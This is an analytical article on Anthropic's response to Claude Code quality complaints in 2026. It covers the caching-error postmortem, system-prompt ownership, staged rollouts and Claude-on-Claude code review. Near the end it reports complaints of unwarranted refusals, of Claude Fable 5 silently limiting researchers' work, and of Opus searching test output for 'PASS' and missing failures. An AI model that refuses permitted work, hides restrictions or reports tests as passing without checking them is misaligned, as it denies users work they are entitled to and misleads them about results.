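Much of the anger in April was about how Anthropic had answered complaints. According to Nolan, executives first attributed the problems to changes that reduced waiting time and token use, and said the company had announced those changes in its changelog. In early April bcherny pointed to the dialog about the lower default effort level and listed ways to raise it. This advice was useful to people who had never touched the setting, but it didn't help those who already used high effort or whose sessions had lost their reasoning. It also implied that these users could have avoided the trouble themselves.

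Several users said they felt "gaslit". Muratcan Koylan, who works at Sully.ai, wrote that the replies made people start "questioning the quality of your own work". "Gaslit" usually implies that someone knows the truth and denies it. Anthropic probably wasn't doing that in the first days of April, when it had yet to confirm the caching error.

The company's answer to Axios, in an article published on April 16, is harder to defend. Asked about the complaints, Anthropic pointed to Cherny's March 6 post on how to change the effort level. The article does not report Anthropic mentioning an error that had made Claude forgetful, which the company had already found and fixed by then unless Axios asked almost a week before publication.

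LeadDev's *How Anthropic’s silence fueled a Claude Code trust crisis* (2026) reports a seven-week gap between the first change and the explanation. That is correct for the lower default, but Anthropic had announced that change on the first day, although incompletely. The caching error is a better example of silence. Anthropic explained it in the postmortem, 28 days after releasing it and 13 days after fixing it.

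Nolan reports that Dave Kennedy, chief executive of the security firm TrustedSec, welcomed the explanation but called the month-long wait "crummy". Kennedy had earlier told Forbes that his team had measured a 47% drop in the quality of Claude's code. Another user noticed that Anthropic published the postmortem on the day OpenAI released GPT-5.5. This is weak evidence that Anthropic timed the postmortem to coincide with the release, since it had shipped its last fix only three days earlier.

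Anthropic rejected the charge that it hadn't been transparent, telling Fortune that the problems had specific technical causes "that we documented in full in our postmortem". The postmortem explains the mechanisms in unusual detail, but "in full" is too strong. It doesn't give the number of affected users, identify the prompt changes that made the length instruction harmful, or mention that Cherny had found steps with no reasoning.

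Rajesh Jethwa, chief technology officer of the consultancy Digiterre, told LeadDev that developers most want a signal during an incident, even before anyone knows the cause. He praised @ClaudeDevs for sharing technical detail but said such communication works best before problems start. Kris Kang of JetBrains, which makes programming tools, said that without notice developers can't tell whether to blame their code, their prompt, the model or the tools around it.

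Anthropic already has a status page for ongoing faults, but uses it mainly for failed requests. Anthropic's *Degraded performance for Claude Fable 5.2* (2026), posted on November 27, was about elevated errors, though its title suggests worse answers. The company had deployed a fix within six minutes of its first notice. It used the page for answer quality in September 2025 and could do so again, but deciding when would be difficult. Failed requests are easy to count, but complaints can surge without any underlying fault, and users would soon ignore a warning that appeared after every surge.

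### Control over the system prompt

In July, Cat Wu and Thariq Shihipar of the Claude Code team said in an interview that the system prompt now has a code owner, who must approve any change to it (Willison, 2026, *A Fireside Chat with Cat and Thariq from the Claude Code team*). This is a real control, but an owner can approve a harmful line just as easily as a test can miss one. Anthropic had promised to run a broad set of evaluations for each model at every change, and neither Wu nor Shihipar described doing that.

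The evidence for continued ablations is somewhat better. Anthropic reported that it removed over 80% of the prompt for its newest models with no measurable loss, so it almost certainly compared scores with and without the text. But it may have compared only the whole old prompt with the whole new one, which would not measure the effect of each line.

The same cut suggests that Anthropic can now limit a prompt change to the models it is meant for, since the shorter prompt went to models such as Opus 5 and Fable 5. Its promised method of enforcing this is less reassuring, because it relies on guidance added to Anthropic's own CLAUDE.md file, which a model can overlook. It would be stricter to use an automated check that compares the prompts for two models and blocks a change that appears in both by mistake.

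Outsiders can make that comparison by running one version of Claude Code with two models and recording the requests. *Claude Code 2.0 System Prompt Changes* compared two versions in a similar way in 2025 and found that the prompt had shrunk from 188 lines to 169, with 7 lines added and 26 removed. Anthropic would be breaking its promise if a line written for a new model appeared in an older model's prompt.

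The release notes now mention some changes to what the model reads. On November 6, Anthropic (2026) listed a change in what Claude is told after safeguards stop a subagent, and on November 9 it listed new design guidance that treats two typefaces as good defaults. Since Anthropic announces even its advice on typefaces, it isn't hiding prompt changes as a matter of policy, but these entries can't show whether it announces all of them. A longer list of small changes may also make an important one easier to miss.

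### Staff first, then everyone

Wu told Willison that new features go to Anthropic's staff first and reach the public only if enough staff keep using them. Many staff must therefore run something different from what customers have. That doesn't contradict Anthropic's promise to move a larger share of staff to the public build, but the company hasn't published what that share is.

The rule also might not have prevented the lower default effort. Most users kept medium effort, so a test based on how many people keep a feature could have approved the change.

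Even staff who run the exact public build may not get the same behaviour as customers. Claude Code uses feature flags, which let Anthropic turn features on or off for some users without releasing a new version. To reproduce what customers experience, staff also need the same flags and the same prompt.

One exchange in the interview suggests how hard it is to keep track of the differences between the public and internal versions. Willison asked whether the public version ran on a rewrite of Bun, the software that runs Claude Code, and assumed that it didn't. Shihipar replied that the internal version did. Willison later added that everyone appeared to have been getting the rewrite since June 17.

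The evidence on gradual rollouts comes from *How the Claude Code team does code review* (Wang, 2026). The team typically puts an accepted change behind a flag and lets employees use it first. The change then goes to the "latest" release channel, which gets new versions early, and then to "stable". If something goes wrong, the team can turn off the flag quickly. Wang doesn't mention a minimum trial period or extra evaluations for changes that could make Claude less intelligent.

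A gradual rollout helps most if someone compares the users who have the change with those who don't. Suppose 10,000 users have it and another 10,000 are still waiting. If complaints rise from ten a day to twenty in the first group only, the change is a likely cause. If they rise in both groups, the cause is probably something else, such as a viral post. Without this comparison, gradual rollouts could make complaints even harder to reconcile than they were in the spring, because more users would be on different versions at any one time.

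Flags also complicate outside tests, since a tracker might record a drop in performance when Claude Code's version number hasn't changed. Since November 6, users have been able to stop Claude Code from fetching flags without also turning off telemetry. Every flag then keeps its built-in value. Testers can use this to prevent flag changes from affecting their results, but they may end up measuring a configuration that few subscribers use.

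The promise about intelligence should cover changes like the one Anthropic made on November 3. Subagents used to take their effort level from the session. Now, a subagent that runs on a different model from the main conversation uses the level saved for its own model, or that model's default. Someone who works at xhigh on Opus 5.5 and delegates to Haiku 5.5 may now get medium effort from the subagent. Anthropic announced the change, and users can set the level themselves, but the notes include no test results.

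On November 9 it also moved people who had chosen Fable 5.1 to Fable 5.2. Pro and Max users moved at once, while Team and Enterprise users moved only after their organisation allowed it. The notes give the command for switching back. Kang had asked companies to explain what changed, what users should expect and how they can adapt. Entries like these cover what changed and how to adapt, but developers still have to find out from experience whether the work gets better or worse.

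### Old conversations

The change most similar to the March caching error appeared in the November 4 entry. Anthropic removed a fix that had preserved the model's thinking when a user resumed a conversation begun on version 2.1.286 or earlier. According to the notes, "That thinking can now be dropped".

This problem will probably do less harm than in March. It affects only conversations started on older versions, so it will fade as people finish them, and there is no sign in the entry that Claude Code keeps discarding new reasoning. Anthropic also disclosed the problem, whereas its notes for April 10 had left out the fix for the caching error. Still, the entry was one of more than 20 that day, and a developer whose agent had forgotten a plan would have needed to know which version the conversation began on to tell whether the entry applied.

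The summaries that have replaced long idle sessions since October carry a different risk, because they can misstate or omit parts of the conversation. On October 30, Anthropic extended them to VS Code and the desktop app, for conversations of at least 200,000 tokens. Zheng Jiamei (2026) had described this problem with summaries of agents' work in August, on the Chinese technology site Leiphone. A summary can present a guess as fact, for example by turning "we suspect the cache" into a statement that the cache is at fault. It can also leave out a restriction that still applies, so that the model no longer has it in its context.

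A summary could also improve the work. Zheng was writing about complaints that Fable 5 deteriorated once its context, the text it can take into account at once, was only 20 to 30% full (200,000 to 300,000 tokens out of a million). Zheng attributes this to an agent's history containing several versions of the same file, tests that failed and later passed, and disproved theories. The model can find all of these but has to work out which still apply. A good summary would leave out the outdated ones. Anthropic could test whether summaries help overall by continuing the same idle sessions with and without them and comparing the results, but it hasn't published such a test.

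### Who reviews the code

By October Claude was writing about 90% of Claude Code, according to Wang. Before anyone opens a pull request, Claude runs the tests and a second agent reviews the change without seeing the first agent's conversation. Other agents then search for bugs in parallel, and another group votes on each finding. A separate review covers security problems. A classifier then sets whether zero, one or two people must approve the change, though changes to some parts of the code always need a person's approval.

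The team wants most changes to involve at most one human, who can be the author, without an increase in incidents or in changes it has to undo. Between June and September, the number of accepted pull requests more than doubled, while the share that had to be undone fell by more than 40%.

This is encouraging, but the number of faulty changes may not have fallen. For example, if the team reverted 5% of 1,000 changes in June and 3% of 2,000 in September, the number reverted would have risen from 50 to 60. Agents may also split work into smaller pull requests, which would lower the share reverted without improving the product. And the team can revert only changes it has recognised as mistakes, so the lower default effort would have counted as a success for its first 34 days.

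Wu said the team decided where it could do without human reviewers by looking for files in which automated review was catching "100% of the issues". That percentage can include only issues that somebody found. Human and automated reviewers both passed the caching change, so it would have looked like perfect agreement when it was accepted. To address this, the team adds the pull requests responsible for an incident to a test set, so that later versions of the automated reviewer must catch them.

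That practice is the best evidence that Anthropic has worked on its reviewer as promised. There is less evidence about the customer version. Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* introduced the tool in March as a preview for Team and Enterprise customers, and described it as the system that Anthropic ran on nearly every pull request. The tool was therefore probably among the reviewers that missed the caching error later that month. The autumn release notes list new features for it, such as a chart of findings by severity, but the entries from October 30 to November 10 don't mention context from additional repositories.

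Anthropic needs that context even more because of how its team now works. InfoQ's *Anthropic Says Nobody Needs a Mental Model of Claude Code* (2026) reports the team's claim that nobody keeps a complete picture of the code in mind. The caching error arose from how Claude Code, the API and the model's thinking interact, so a person or agent who knows only one of these is likely to miss it. InfoQ also describes a pull request that went through more than fifty rounds of review overnight.

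The many layers of review help only if they don't all make the same mistakes. Six reviewers that each miss half of all faults would together miss one in 64 if their misses were independent, but half if they all missed the same ones. In *Claude Reviewing Claude*, paddo (2026) raises this objection to Anthropic's process, in which every automated reviewer is Claude. In paddo's logs, a second model reviewed 51 changes that Claude had passed and found a serious bug in 29 of them.

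With so few cases, the true rate behind the 57% could easily be anywhere from 43% to 70%. A larger doubt is whether the second model found the bugs because it was a different model or because the code was being checked a second time. Another run of Claude might have caught many of them, which paddo could test by giving Claude the same changes again and counting the bugs it finds. The 51 changes may also have been riskier than average, if paddo asked for a second opinion mainly when something seemed doubtful. Even so, the result is a good reason for Anthropic to try a reviewer from another company, at least on the parts of the code where a fault would be hard to notice.

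### Complaints since April

A usage-limit fault on June 18 affected about 3% of Pro and Max users. The April postmortem gave no figure for the share of users affected by the earlier problems. Also in June, AI researchers complained that Claude Fable 5 was silently limiting some of their work. A hidden restriction differs from a decline in quality, but users who don't know about it may see only a worse answer.

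Complaints about quality returned with almost every new model. Maier (2026), in *Both Columns, One Vendor*, counts 35 reports of unwarranted refusals from Claude Code users, then a monthly record, in April, when Opus 4.7 came out. Within a week of Opus 5's release on July 24, users complained that it buried its answers in explanation and rewrote large parts of a project to fix a small bug. Zheng's August article adds that Sonnet 5 had disappointed people and that they could hardly tell Fable 5 from the cheaper Opus 5.

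The AI Downside's *'Absolutely Horrendous'* (2026) collected more complaints from Hacker News on September 1 and 2. One user called Fable 5.1, which was at most two days old, "absolutely horrendous". Another said Opus had got worse, and described it running a set of tests and searching the output for "PASS", which missed the failures. The site exists to document AI's downsides, so it is a poor guide to how common such experiences were, though it reports that other users defended the models.

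Most of these complaints compare a new model with an older one, so they can't show that a product got worse after people began using it. The report about Opus could describe such a decline, and it is specific enough for someone to check in the session's log. But a model might make a mistake like the careless search for "PASS" at any time. To show a decline, the user would need to count how often it happened before and after the suspected change.

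Maier's main objection is that outsiders can't check Anthropic's own comparisons between models. He thinks a company can set the quality of a hosted model with a control that customers can't see, even without any fault or bad intent. The effort level partly fits, since users can change it but Anthropic sets what each level means. Outsiders can run the same tasks on two models, or on one model at two dates, but they can't tell whether a change in the score came from the model, the meaning of the effort level or a flag.

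Anthropic doesn't appear to have published another quality postmortem as of early December 2026. There may have been no fault serious enough to need one, or the company may have missed a fault, or fixed one and explained it only in a forum reply, as it did in January. Its April promises don't commit it to publishing postmortems for future faults.
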